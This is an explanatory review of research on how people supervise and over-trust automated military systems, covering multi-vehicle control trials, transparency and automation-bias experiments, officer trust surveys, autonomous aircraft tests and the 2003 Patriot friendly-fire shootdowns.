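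The US Air Force Research Laboratory led the development of IMPACT, a system that lets one operator command aircraft, ground vehicles and boats together. *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)* (Draper, Calhoun and colleagues, 2017) describes a control station whose software allocates vehicles, plans routes and recommends courses of action. The operator gives orders by calling "plays", as a football captain calls rehearsed moves. To watch a building, the operator selects the air surveillance play and points to the building. The software recommends an aircraft, using factors such as travel time and fuel, and finds the quickest route that avoids no-fly zones. The operator then accepts the plan, edits it or steers the vehicle by hand. Editing is useful when the operator has information that the software lacks, such as how far a camera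 can see that day.

In the experiments, operators used uncrewed vehicles to defend a simulated military base. The vehicles patrolled until a message arrived about, for example, a suspicious boat, and the operator then decided which to take off patrol. A separate sensor operator, played by the experimenters, interpreted the camera images and reported the results. The number of vehicles per operator in these experiments therefore leaves out at least one person a real mission would need.

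The first experiment used six vehicles and a 20-minute mission. In the second, eight people with military experience each commanded twelve vehicles in four one-hour trials, two with IMPACT and two with a control station that had no plays. They performed better on several measures with IMPACT, rated it easier to use and needed significantly fewer mouse clicks. Draper and colleagues concluded that the approach supports effective management of a dozen simulated vehicles. The comparison shows that one person can command many vehicles better with plays than without them. It did not test whether one person with plays does as well as several operators with fewer vehicles each, which an armed force would need to know before cutting crews.

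Operators could also call plays by touch or speech, but they rarely did. Of 388 plays in the second experiment, they called three by speech and none by touch. The speech software got about 23% of words wrong even when operators kept to its grammar. Two operators called plays by speech but went on to other plays before confirming the spoken ones, which took an average of more than 14 minutes to complete. Even if the plan is sound, an operator could wrongly believe that an aircraft is on its way when the order still needs a click to confirm it.

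Speech was more popular for asking questions, such as which vehicle could reach the flight line soonest. A language model could remove the need to learn a fixed vocabulary, which several operators in the first experiment had not fully mastered. But operators would then need a way to detect fluent but wrong answers.

### What the 2018 trials measured

In November 2018, more than 100 scientists from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States tried Allied IMPACT, an allied version of the system, at Exercise Autonomous Warrior in Jervis Bay, on Australia's east coast. *Autonomy Strategic Challenge Achievements at Autonomous Warrior 2018* (Pongracic, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2019) reports that it combined 22 components from 14 organisations. One component searched for the areas where a threat was most likely. Another used a virtual human figure to brief operators, answer their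 questions and explain recommendations.

In the best-known result, one operator managed 17 uncrewed vehicles, six of them real. The trials had two parts, and the seven visiting experts who judged the system had a different role in each.

| | Live trials | Simulated trials |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 6 | 7 |
| At the controls | An experienced operator of the system | The visiting experts |
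| Experts' role | Watched, commented and gave ratings | Commanded the vehicles |
| Task | Counter-smuggling, protecting a unit, an attack on a base | Parts of all three, with 35 tasks in an hour |

The figure of 17 appears to come from the live trials, since it included real vehicles. The operator in those trials already knew the system, so the figure shows that the software could connect 17 vehicles and that a skilled person could direct them. Only the simulated trials measured how newcomers performed.

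In those trials the experts completed more than 92% of the mission on average. They answered the commander's queries with over 95% accuracy, in an average of 69 seconds. They took about 100 seconds to respond to an intruder, long enough for a boat at 30 knots to travel about 1.5 km. Whether that is fast enough depends on how far from the base the sensors detect the boat.

The experts reported high awareness of the situation and an acceptable workload, though they dropped some less valuable tasks to keep up. Their trust ratings varied, which Pongracic and colleagues attributed to an immature system, the experts' limited understanding of it, or both. One expert wrote that "More use to build proficiency and trust is required". Pongracic and colleagues also planned to measure accuracy in engaging targets with weapons, but the published results contain no figure for it.

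Six of the seven experts thought the system could reduce the number of people needed, and all seven thought it could shorten response times. These were opinions about a promising prototype. The experts did not do the same tasks with existing equipment for comparison, so it is unknown how much time the system saved.

Later exercises in the series were larger. The Royal Navy (2024) reported that Autonomous Warrior 2024 involved hundreds of people and about 30 autonomous platforms, and aimed to prove that Australia, Britain and the United States could control vehicles belonging to each other's navies. Such a demonstration shows whether the equipment is compatible, but not whether the people controlling the vehicles made good decisions.

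### How many vehicles can one person manage?

A thesis on operator displays, *Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification* (2017), cites a 2010 estimate by the engineer Mary Cummings that one operator can manage about four or five vehicles with a good deal of automation, such as autopilots. Operators in the trials that produced the figures of 12 and 17 gave higher-level orders and left more of the work to software, so those figures do not refute her estimate.

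A simple calculation shows how much the number depends on the work. Suppose each vehicle needs a seconds of attention and can then carry on alone for n seconds. While one vehicle runs alone, the operator can attend to others, so the largest number one person can serve is

N = 1 + n/a.

An operator who spends 30 seconds on each visit to a vehicle, and can then leave it alone for two minutes, can supervise at most five vehicles. To supervise 17 with visits of the same length, the operator must be able to leave each one alone for eight minutes. Better autonomy lengthens the time a vehicle can be left alone, and better displays shorten the visits, so the same person may be able to command five vehicles of one type and 17 of another.

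The formula also assumes that the vehicles need help one after another. In an attack they may all need it at once, and if each of 17 vehicles takes 30 seconds, the last one waits eight minutes. One operator can therefore probably handle far fewer vehicles in combat than on patrol. A force could have a second operator take over some of the vehicles when an attack begins, but this would reduce the expected saving in staff.

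### Accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones

An operator who always accepts the software's plan will be fast, feel little strain, and be right 75% of the time if 75% of the plans are good. To find out whether the operator contributes anything, researchers have to measure the share of good plans accepted (the hit rate) separately from the share of bad plans rejected.

Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that began with radar, turns these shares into two scores. Let H be the hit rate and F the share of bad plans that the operator wrongly accepts. The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, measured in standard deviations. Then

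d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

The score d′ measures how well the operator tells good plans from bad ones. The score c measures the operator's general leaning, and a negative value means a leaning towards agreement. In this invented example, operators use two displays and 75 of every 100 plans are good:

| Display | Good plans accepted | Bad plans rejected | d′ | c | Correct decisions per 100 |
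|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 80% | 70% | 1.37 | −0.16 | 77.5 |
| Detailed | 90% | 70% | 1.81 | −0.38 | 85 |

The detailed display improves overall accuracy and d′, but an average of 7.5 of the 25 bad plans go ahead with either display. A designer could truthfully report that the detailed display helps people use the software more accurately, even though it stops no more of the software's mistakes. Experiments on real displays have produced very similar results.

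### Does showing the machine's reasoning help?

Most of these experiments build on a 2014 model by Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory. It divides transparency into three levels. At the first, the display shows what the software proposes. The second adds the reasons for the proposal, and the third adds the predicted outcome and its uncertainty.

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016), Mercado and colleagues had participants direct a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, software offered a preferred plan and an alternative. Every participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight, the preferred plan was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report, which participants had to take into account themselves.

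Performance, trust and usability ratings rose with transparency, while response time and workload did not. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reports that showing the reasons for a plan raised the hit rate, or correct acceptance, by 11%, to 87%. Adding information about uncertainty raised it only to 89%.

Bhaskara, who worked at DST Group, reviewed this experiment and four other sets of experiments and found that more information was not always better. In a convoy simulation by Wright and colleagues, the software recommended a new route because of dense fog. At the highest level of transparency it also displayed the time of the fog report, which seemed to make the situation more ambiguous, and Bhaskara counted this as a case where extra information made performance worse. The effects on trust were also inconsistent. In the experiment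 by Mercado and colleagues, trust rose only when participants saw the uncertainty, whereas in another it rose when they saw the reasons, and also showing the uncertainty did not raise it further.

Australian researchers then focused on the bad plans in an experiment with 131 undergraduates (average age 20), reported in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024). In each of 200 missions, they chose between two vehicles by comparing travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect each vehicle. Each mission weighted these factors differently, and rain or other conditions on the map could change them. Software recommended one vehicle, and participants had 25 seconds to accept it or choose the other.

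The software was wrong in a quarter of the missions, because it overlooked a condition or miscalculated its effect. With low transparency, participants saw how much weight the software gave each quality. With high transparency, they also saw its calculations in a graph, which left out any condition the software had overlooked. The software sometimes made an error but still recommended the right vehicle, so participants could not simply reject every plan that contained a mistake.

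High transparency had a large positive effect on the hit rate. It also improved d′, sped up correct decisions, lowered workload and increased trust. However, the share of bad plans that participants rejected did not change, even though information that would have revealed the errors was on the screen. Participants also became more inclined to agree overall.

Earlier experiments that the 2024 paper summarises are broadly similar:

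| Experiment | Accepting good plans | Rejecting bad plans | Decision time | Workload | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gegoff and colleagues (2023) | Better | Better only with less reliable software | Faster | Lower | Higher |
| Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) | Better | Smaller benefit than for good plans | No difference | No difference | No difference |
| Undergraduates (2024) | Better | No difference | Faster | Lower | Higher |

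The least favourable result came from Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), whose participants rejected fewer bad plans when transparency was high and became worse at telling good plans from bad. The experiment by Gegoff and colleagues suggests one reason. People who knew the software was fairly unreliable used the extra information to catch mistakes, but those who knew it was highly reliable may not have examined that information closely. If so, improving the software could make its remaining errors harder for the operator to catch.

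Operators who don't check a decision aid's advice may be sensibly saving effort. Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, note that a decision aid can lead operators to evaluate the problem less themselves. They therefore varied both transparency and the risk attached to decisions, and measured how often operators checked the advice. This kind of measure is valuable because it can separate operators who examine a bad plan but misjudge it, and so need a clearer display or more training, from those who never examine it and need a reason to look.

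The cause of the error also affects how easy it is to catch. In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, the operator could reject a bad plan by using an intelligence report that the software had not taken into account. The Australian undergraduates had no independent evidence of this kind. To find a mistake, they had to repeat the software's calculation in 25 seconds, using conditions that both they and the software could see.

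Displaying the software's confidence did not solve the problem. About half of the undergraduates saw whether the software was "highly" (90%) or "somewhat" (60%) confident. When it was only somewhat confident, they took longer and rejected more bad plans but also more good ones, so the gains and losses cancelled out.

In an older experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, pilots made good use of confidence information when handling ice on an aircraft. The software was right only 25% of the time when its confidence was low, so rejecting its advice was usually correct. When software is right 60% of the time, a person who cannot tell good plans from bad does better by accepting them all, as long as both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. If following a bad plan does three times as much harm as following a good one does good, accepting is better only when the chance of the plan being right is above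 75%, and a 60% rating becomes a good reason to reject it. A confidence display is therefore most useful when the confidence it shows changes whether the operator should accept the plan.

Letting operators choose their own level of transparency has not helped either. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, by Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, operators who did so were no more accurate than those with a fixed level. The combined evidence supports showing operators the reasons for a plan, since this usually helps them use good advice without slowing them down, but it does not support relying on a transparent display to protect against bad advice.

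### From students to military operators

The undergraduates in the 2024 experiment had only one task and finished in two hours, including training. They could earn up to A$30 for good performance. A military operator has far more practice and much more to lose, but must also answer the radio, follow a changing battle and stay alert through a long shift. It is hard to predict which of these differences matters most.

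The 2024 paper cites studies of professionals, including soldiers, ship's navigators and nuclear plant operators, which generally found that transparency improved performance. In an experiment with 34 navigators, more information about a collision-avoidance system improved their awareness of the situation without adding to their workload. These studies make it less likely that transparency helps only students, but they do not show that professionals reliably reject bad plans.

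The frequency of errors is a more serious problem. The undergraduates met a bad plan in one mission out of four, had been told to expect mistakes, and learned after every mission whether the software had been right. If one plan in 1,000 were bad in service and an operator received 20 plans an hour, the operator would meet a bad one about every 50 hours and might not find out afterwards that it was bad. Since people in the experiment by Gegoff and colleagues checked reliable software less well, laboratory rejection rates probably overstate how often operators would reject bad plans in service.

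None of the transparency experiments included an enemy trying to mislead the operator. The experimenters planted errors that a careful person could find, such as a missing symbol on a graph. But an enemy who feeds false positions into the system could make the map, the calculation and the explanation all agree.

Some trials have used soldiers and real weapons. In 2020, US Army crews at Fort Carson in Colorado operated a crewed vehicle alongside armed robotic vehicles in live-fire gunnery and training exercises. Brewer, Baker and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, assessed the crews' performance and introduced measures of trust across the whole team. These crews resemble a combat unit more closely than a single student at a screen does, though neither setting includes an enemy.

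More recent military experiments with AI have often been about planning, which comes before anyone supervises a vehicle. Breaking Defense (2026) reported on a US Air Force experiment that compared human operators with AI planning tools. Colonel Ohlund, who works on the Air Force's project to connect its forces, said his team had not seen any hallucinations, the confident-sounding false statements that generative AI can produce. In other recent Air Force tests, planning algorithms made subtle errors.

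Ohlund warned against reading too much into the comparison. His team gave the operators a problem outside their normal training and one hour to solve it. People who plan such missions every day might do better. Subtle errors are harder for people to catch than obvious ones, so a useful next experiment would plant subtle faults in the AI's plans and count how many the operators found.

### Pilots and autonomous aircraft

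A pilot who works with an autonomous aircraft already has a demanding job and may be sitting in the aircraft the software is flying. DARPA began the Air Combat Evolution programme in 2019 to find out whether pilots would leave close-range manoeuvring to software while they managed the wider battle.

To measure trust, researchers at the University of Iowa used a two-seat L-29 jet trainer. The participant, a pilot, worked on a battle-management task while software appeared to fly the aircraft, although a safety pilot in the other seat was moving the controls according to the software's commands. Sensors recorded the participant's physical responses and gaze direction, so researchers could compare the time spent looking outside to check on the aircraft with the time spent on the task.

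The method has an advantage over most laboratory studies because the pilot is physically at risk if the manoeuvre goes wrong. It also measures behaviour that matters for the mission, since a pilot who keeps checking the software has less attention for the battle. But to tell calibrated trust from complacency, researchers would need to vary how well the software flew and see whether the pilot's checking changed in response.

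The programme then moved to the X-62A, an F-16 fighter modified for research. Software trained by machine learning first flew it in December 2022. In September 2023 the software flew the X-62A in simulated dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA said the team had by then made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of software. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could take over at any time, but did not need to during the dogfights.

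These flights showed that learned software could manoeuvre a real fighter near another aircraft while following safety rules. DARPA did not announce who won. The flights provide less evidence about teamwork, because the safety pilots' job was to watch one aircraft closely and intervene if necessary. A pilot commanding several uncrewed aircraft from a distance could not watch any of them that closely.

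Trials of uncrewed combat aircraft have since tested that kind of command. The MQ-28 Ghost Bat is an uncrewed jet that Boeing developed with the Royal Australian Air Force. In June 2025, Boeing announced that an operator aboard an E-7A Wedgetail, a large surveillance aircraft, had commanded two flying MQ-28s and a simulated one on a mission against an airborne target. In December 2025, an MQ-28 destroyed a target drone with an air-to-air missile. A crewed Super Hornet fighter supplied tracking data, and the E-7A's crew authorised the shot.

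The December test kept a human in the loop for weapon use and split the human role between two crews, so the people who authorised the shot relied partly on data from a sensor aboard another aircraft. Boeing's announcements described who gave the commands and what the aircraft did, but included no measurements of the operators' workload or how they handled a mistaken track.

The US Air Force calls its equivalent the Collaborative Combat Aircraft. The first two prototypes, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, first flew in August and October 2025. Also in October, the pilot of an F-22 fighter used a tablet to command an MQ-20, an older uncrewed jet used as a stand-in for such aircraft. The flight showed that the radio link and the tablet worked from inside a fighter.

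The pilot of a single-seat F-22 must fly and fight while commanding uncrewed aircraft, whereas an E-7A operator has a workstation and a crew to share the work. If researchers established how many vehicles one of them can supervise, that limit would not apply to the other. To measure how this extra work affects a fighter pilot, testers could have the same pilots fly the same missions with and without an uncrewed partner and compare how quickly they notice threats to their own aircraft.

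## Do people correct a machine that is wrong about a target?

People have more reason to check a machine's advice about a target than its advice about which vehicle to send, because a mistake can kill civilians rather than waste fuel or time. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had 135 students, and later 423 American adults online, judge targets in a simulated drone war alongside a robot. When the robot disagreed with them, participants usually gave up their own answer, although the robot had not analysed the images.

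### A robot that disagreed at random

Before the task, participants saw pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike, so that they would take their decisions seriously. Each then directed 12 simulated flights, which all followed the same steps:

1. Eight grey aerial photographs of buildings flashed past, each for 650 milliseconds. Four carried a tick, which meant enemy fighters, and four carried a tilde (~), which meant civilians.
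2. One of the photographs came back without its symbol. The participant said whether it had shown enemies or civilians, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.
3. The robot agreed or disagreed. It disagreed on half of the flights, whether or not the participant was right.
4. The participant answered again and gave a new confidence rating.
5. The robot commented once more, and the participant fired a missile or withdrew.

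Participants did not learn during the task which answers were right. The robot told them that its software could process such images but was fallible, and that the final decisions were theirs. According to the instructions, leaving enemies alive would lead to civilian deaths, so participants could not avoid harm by refusing to fire.

| | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
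| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Reversed their decision on firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

After a disagreement, the online adults were right less than half the time. When the robot agreed, participants in both groups kept their answer at least about 98% of the time. Across all flights, accuracy therefore fell from 72% to about 63% among the students and from 65% to about 53% among the online adults.

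When the robot agreed with participants, their confidence rose by an average of 16 points, though its agreement contained no information. Confidence fell by eight or nine points among participants who kept their answer when the robot disagreed. Those who switched to the robot's answer were still unsure, with an average confidence of 48 among the students and 54 among the online participants, yet most decisions on whether to fire followed the robot.

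People did resist the robot in some ways. They were less likely to change a right answer than a wrong one. They were also less likely to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, so they were more easily swayed against an attack than towards one.

The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-size humanoid in the room was no more persuasive than the same figure on a screen. In the online experiment, participants changed their answers 68% or 69% of the time for robots that talked about each decision, compared with 65% for one that only displayed text.

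### Was it a mistake to follow the robot?

When the robot disagreed, exactly one of the two answers was right. Let s be the probability that the person's first answer is right, and r the probability that the machine's is. If they fail independently,

P(machine right | they disagree) = r(1 − s) / [r(1 − s) + s(1 − r)].

The students were right about 72% of the time. The robot was guessing, so it was right 50% of the time overall but in only 28% of its disagreements with the students. A machine that was right 90% of the time would have been right in 78% of the disagreements, and students would have gained by always following it. Following the machine is the better choice whenever it is right more often than the person.

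Online participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Changing their answers made sense given that they thought the robot was better. Their mistake was to think so when their only evidence was the robot's manner and its description of itself. They gave the ratings after the task, though, so some may have been justifying changes they had already made.

Holbrook and colleagues thought people could reasonably have concluded that a robot which disagreed with them half the time was faulty, but the disagreement rate was weak evidence. A person who is right 72% of the time and a machine that is right 90% of the time would disagree on 32% of flights, or about four in 12, and the robot disagreed on six. Few people could tell a random robot from a good one by a difference of two flights. To do better, they needed feedback on earlier answers or another look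 at the evidence, and the experiment gave them neither.

### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes an experiment with about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants looked at a drawing of an aircraft and decided from its features whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had either ten or seven seconds.

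In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" or still being tested and trained. In fact, they decided at random whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. How often they did so after AI advice depended on their background in AI. The researchers measured three parts of that background: knowledge (quiz questions), familiarity (exposure to news and conversation about AI), and experience (programming or use of AI applications).

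| Background in AI | Chance of changing at the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn interpret the curve as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. On this view, people with almost no background distrust AI and use it too little, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. People with some background rely on it too much, and those with the most background know when to question it.

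The curve alone can't establish this because it includes every change of answer, even changes from wrong to right. A person who changes their answer less often may be rejecting good advice as well as bad. The changes that either corrected an error or introduced one are better evidence. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of these changes that corrected an error rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

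The results at the top of the knowledge scale also come from very few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions fully correctly. The researchers measured people's background without changing it, and people who study AI may differ in other ways that make them careful. The curve therefore does not prove that a course on AI would have the same effect.

Skill at the task itself also mattered. Participants who got every practice round wrong changed their answer after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every round right. The skilled group also distinguished between advisers, following a well-tested AI about 20% of the time and an unfinished one 16% of the time.

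### West Point cadets

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared them with the 702 civilians in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. When given advice, the cadets changed their answer in 14% of rounds and the civilians in 23%. The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer for a well-tested adviser as for an unfinished one, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Neither group responded significantly differently to AI and human advisers.

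The civilians followed wrong AI advice in 9% of the easier rounds, in which all the features needed for a correct answer were visible. This is much lower than the 58% and 67% in the drone experiments, but those figures count only the flights on which the robot disagreed, whereas the 9% appears to cover every easier round with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed. If the advice was wrong half the time and the civilians' first answers were right about half the time, as in practice, they abandoned roughly a third of their right answers when the AI contradicted them.

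Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias than the civilians, and suggest that military education and exposure to AI may be the reason. The cadets knew more about AI, worried more about its dangers, and were less inclined to think it more accurate than people. Yet the two groups scored nearly the same on average on a scale of trust in AI, 0.61 for the cadets and 0.59 for the civilians.

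A simpler explanation for much of the difference in behaviour is that the cadets were better at recognising the aircraft. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got only 52%, barely better than guessing. People who can recognise the aircraft have less reason to take advice, and the reported rates of changing answers do not account for this. Another difference is that the civilians took part in 2022, before ChatGPT made many people familiar with AI's mistakes. To isolate the effect of education, researchers would need to compare cadets who had taken a course on AI with equally skilled cadets who had not.

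The cadets' response to the well-tested adviser was also a response to a label, because "extensive testing" made the advice no more accurate in this experiment. That makes the response less reassuring than the researchers thought when they took it as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Trusting labels is a good habit in a force whose labels are true, but it is dangerous if a contractor has tested the system in the wrong conditions.

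### What officers approve and what they trust

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed more senior officers, at the Army and Naval War Colleges, about the systems they would trust (*AI, trust, and the war room*, 2026). He used a conjoint survey, in which people rate several versions of something whose features vary at random, so that researchers can estimate the effect of each feature. Most of the officers were between 36 and 55, and the US military will choose its generals and admirals from this group.

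The officers imagined the US Army adopting a new AI-enabled technology in a large war against an equally powerful enemy. They rated their trust in nine versions of the technology, which differed in where it operated, its purpose, its precision, how much control people kept, the number of civilians killed, the number of soldiers saved, its contribution to the mission, how it was regulated and which other countries used it. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust).

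Greater precision raised average trust from 0.59 for moderately precise systems to 0.62 for substantially precise ones and 0.70 for the most precise. Officers also trusted systems for gathering intelligence (0.68) or protecting forces (0.66) more than systems for strikes. International regulation and some human control raised trust as well.

The officers rated systems whose results they already knew, because each description included the casualties. An officer deciding whether to approve a real target does not have that information. The survey also did not test whether officers would notice a mistake, which may be harder when a system is more precise. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

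In *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023), Lushenko argues that officers can support the use of systems they do not trust, and calls this a serious problem. In a 2024 commentary for the Brookings Institution, Lushenko reports that service members questioned the merits of human-machine teaming in a hypothetical war with a near-equal enemy.

An officer can have good reasons to approve a system they distrust. It may keep soldiers out of danger, or the enemy may already have one. Policymakers may also leave the officer no choice. The danger is further down the chain of command, because people sometimes trust an AI after seeing others use it. A junior operator who has to check the targets may take the officer's approval as evidence that the system works, and may never hear about the officer's doubts.

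### Doubting a machine's morals but trusting its eyes

Some military participants have been sceptical of machine advice. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of ethical decisions, people received advice from either a robot or a human. Those advised by the robot often said that a computer could not understand morality, even when they agreed with the robot's suggestion, and none reported following it blindly. One found the machine "useful for intel" but did "not particularly trust it for advice".

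This kind of scepticism would not have helped in the drone experiments, where the robot made a factual claim about a photograph and no moral judgement. An operator may refuse to let software decide how many deaths are acceptable but still accept its claim that a building contains only fighters, and accepting that claim largely settles the moral decision.

### Which remedies help people reject wrong advice?

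None of the experiments on drone strikes or aircraft randomly assigned people to receive training, a delay before approval or a second reviewer. They show, however, that some measures mainly make people agree with the machine more often. People were more likely to follow an adviser described as well tested, even though its advice was no better, and having the robot speak had a similar but smaller effect. In the vehicle experiment, explanations helped undergraduates accept good advice but not reject bad advice.

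Asking people to judge first, as Strigini and colleagues preferred for breast screening, did not stop them from deferring to the machine either. Participants in the drone and aircraft experiments all committed to an answer before they received advice, and many still changed it. They might have deferred even more if they had seen the advice first, but the experiments had no group that did.

A recorded first answer may be more useful if a later change of mind cannot override it. Suppose the force attacks only when the person's first answer and the machine's answer are both "enemy". The table shows this rule applied to the students' results, assuming they made errors equally often on enemies and civilians.

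| What decides the attack | Civilian sites attacked | Enemy sites attacked |
|---|---|---|
| The person's first answer | 28% | 72% |
| The person's answer after hearing the robot | 37% | 63% |
| First answer and robot must both say "enemy" | 14% | 36% |

With a robot that chooses at random, the rule cancels half of all attacks, on civilian and enemy sites alike. With a machine that is right 90% of the time and whose errors are independent of the person's, the rule would lead to attacks on about 3% of civilian sites and 65% of enemy sites. Following that machine without any human check would mean attacking 10% of civilian sites and 90% of enemy sites. The rule would protect civilians less if the person and the machine failed on the same images.

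Holbrook and colleagues propose cognitive forcing, such as showing the machine's advice only after people have deliberated or when they ask for it. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced overtrust among people planning healthy meals. This is direct evidence that the measures can help, but people planning meals have time to think and do not face an enemy. Kahn and colleagues likewise cite work by Romeo and Conti that supports designs which make people check the machine's output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

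A second reviewer who simply announces an opinion may not help. In the nine-country experiment, people followed both human analysts and machines, and the most persuasive adviser was a well-tested human analyst whose advice was wrong half the time. A second reviewer should therefore also judge before learning what the first reviewer or the machine decided.

The most promising evidence for training is that people with more skill at the task, and people with a strong background in AI, made better use of advice. Neither finding comes from a trial of training. A force could run one cheaply by giving half of a class practice on cases where the machine is wrong, with feedback after each, then testing everyone on new images. The test should score how often people reject wrong advice separately from how often they accept good advice.

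### From the laboratory to war

The percentages from these experiments will not carry over to a military headquarters, because the experimental advisers were designed to be wrong half the time. A machine with that error rate would probably fail its first trials.

Real operators can also do more than answer yes or no. They may be able to watch a building for longer, ask for another sensor or hold fire. Rules of engagement can also help. The students who gave in to the robot ended with an average confidence of 48 out of 100, so a rule requiring 85 would have stopped most of the attacks they made after giving in. But if commanders press for more targets, operators may learn to report the confidence the rule requires.

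Colleagues can catch mistakes, but they can also repeat the machine's answer until everyone seems to agree. Training does not remove this danger, since the crews involved in the 2003 Patriot missile shootdowns were soldiers using their own equipment.

The participants risked nothing, which could bias the results in either direction. Responsibility for real deaths might make an operator more careful, or more willing to let the machine share the blame. Defense One (2026) reported that the West Point researchers wanted to test whether the pressures of battle would make military personnel more likely to trust faulty outputs. The survey took a median of 12 minutes and could reproduce little of that pressure.

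The nine-country experiment included short time limits and hidden features, and people changed their answers three to four percentage points more often in the harder rounds, although some of that was reasonable because they could see less. Operators in a long war are also tired, and targeting software of the kind used in Gaza and Iran can give them more recommendations than they have time to examine. None of these experiments measured a person's judgement after eight hours of that work.

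## What do accidents and safety systems in service show about oversight?

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this happened. Air defence crews watch automated systems for whole shifts in which nothing usually happens. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who ran the Army's air defence centre, asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". John Hawley, an Army psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, led the research that followed.

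Patriot consists of a radar, a control station and missile launchers. Its software tracks objects in the air and classifies them by how they fly. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. In either mode, the operator can abort a missile in flight.

### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado with a crew of two was returning to its base in Kuwait. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry into the accident that followed.

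As the Tornado began its descent, a Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The software's criteria for these missiles covered many types from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and were broad enough to include a descending Tornado.

The crew checked the track with the identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which sends a radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer. Its IFF equipment had a fault, probably in the power supply, and no warning appeared in the cockpit. The battery could have used a second, unencrypted IFF mode, but it had not loaded the codes. Its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery and did not have the wider picture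 of where friendly aircraft were.

The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The inquiry judged that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused their training on recognising false alarms. US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" (American Forces Press Service, 2004).

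The crew's check gave them little protection because the software had already used the missing IFF reply to classify the track. They were counting the same evidence twice, an error Amin and colleagues call correlation neglect. A list of friendly flights or a link to another radar would have given them evidence independent of the Tornado's faulty equipment.

### The F/A-18

After the first shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They told batteries to put their launchers on standby, so the software could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

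Some days later, electromagnetic interference caused a Patriot radar to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the officer wanted only to prepare, and did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The first available launcher fired. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor switched on its own seeker, found no ballistic missile and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Nathan White.

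The people involved had little time. Detection, discussion and interception all had to fit within the missile's flight time, which course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give as three to four minutes for one Iraqi type. The standby rule added a human decision, but its effect depended on a mode set elsewhere, because in automatic mode an order to get ready was also an order to fire.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer because it thought there was enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley considered this hindsight. He thought the crews did what the Army had trained them to do, and he doubted that they knew they had hit an aircraft. The military took more than 20 months to release its report (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*). White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

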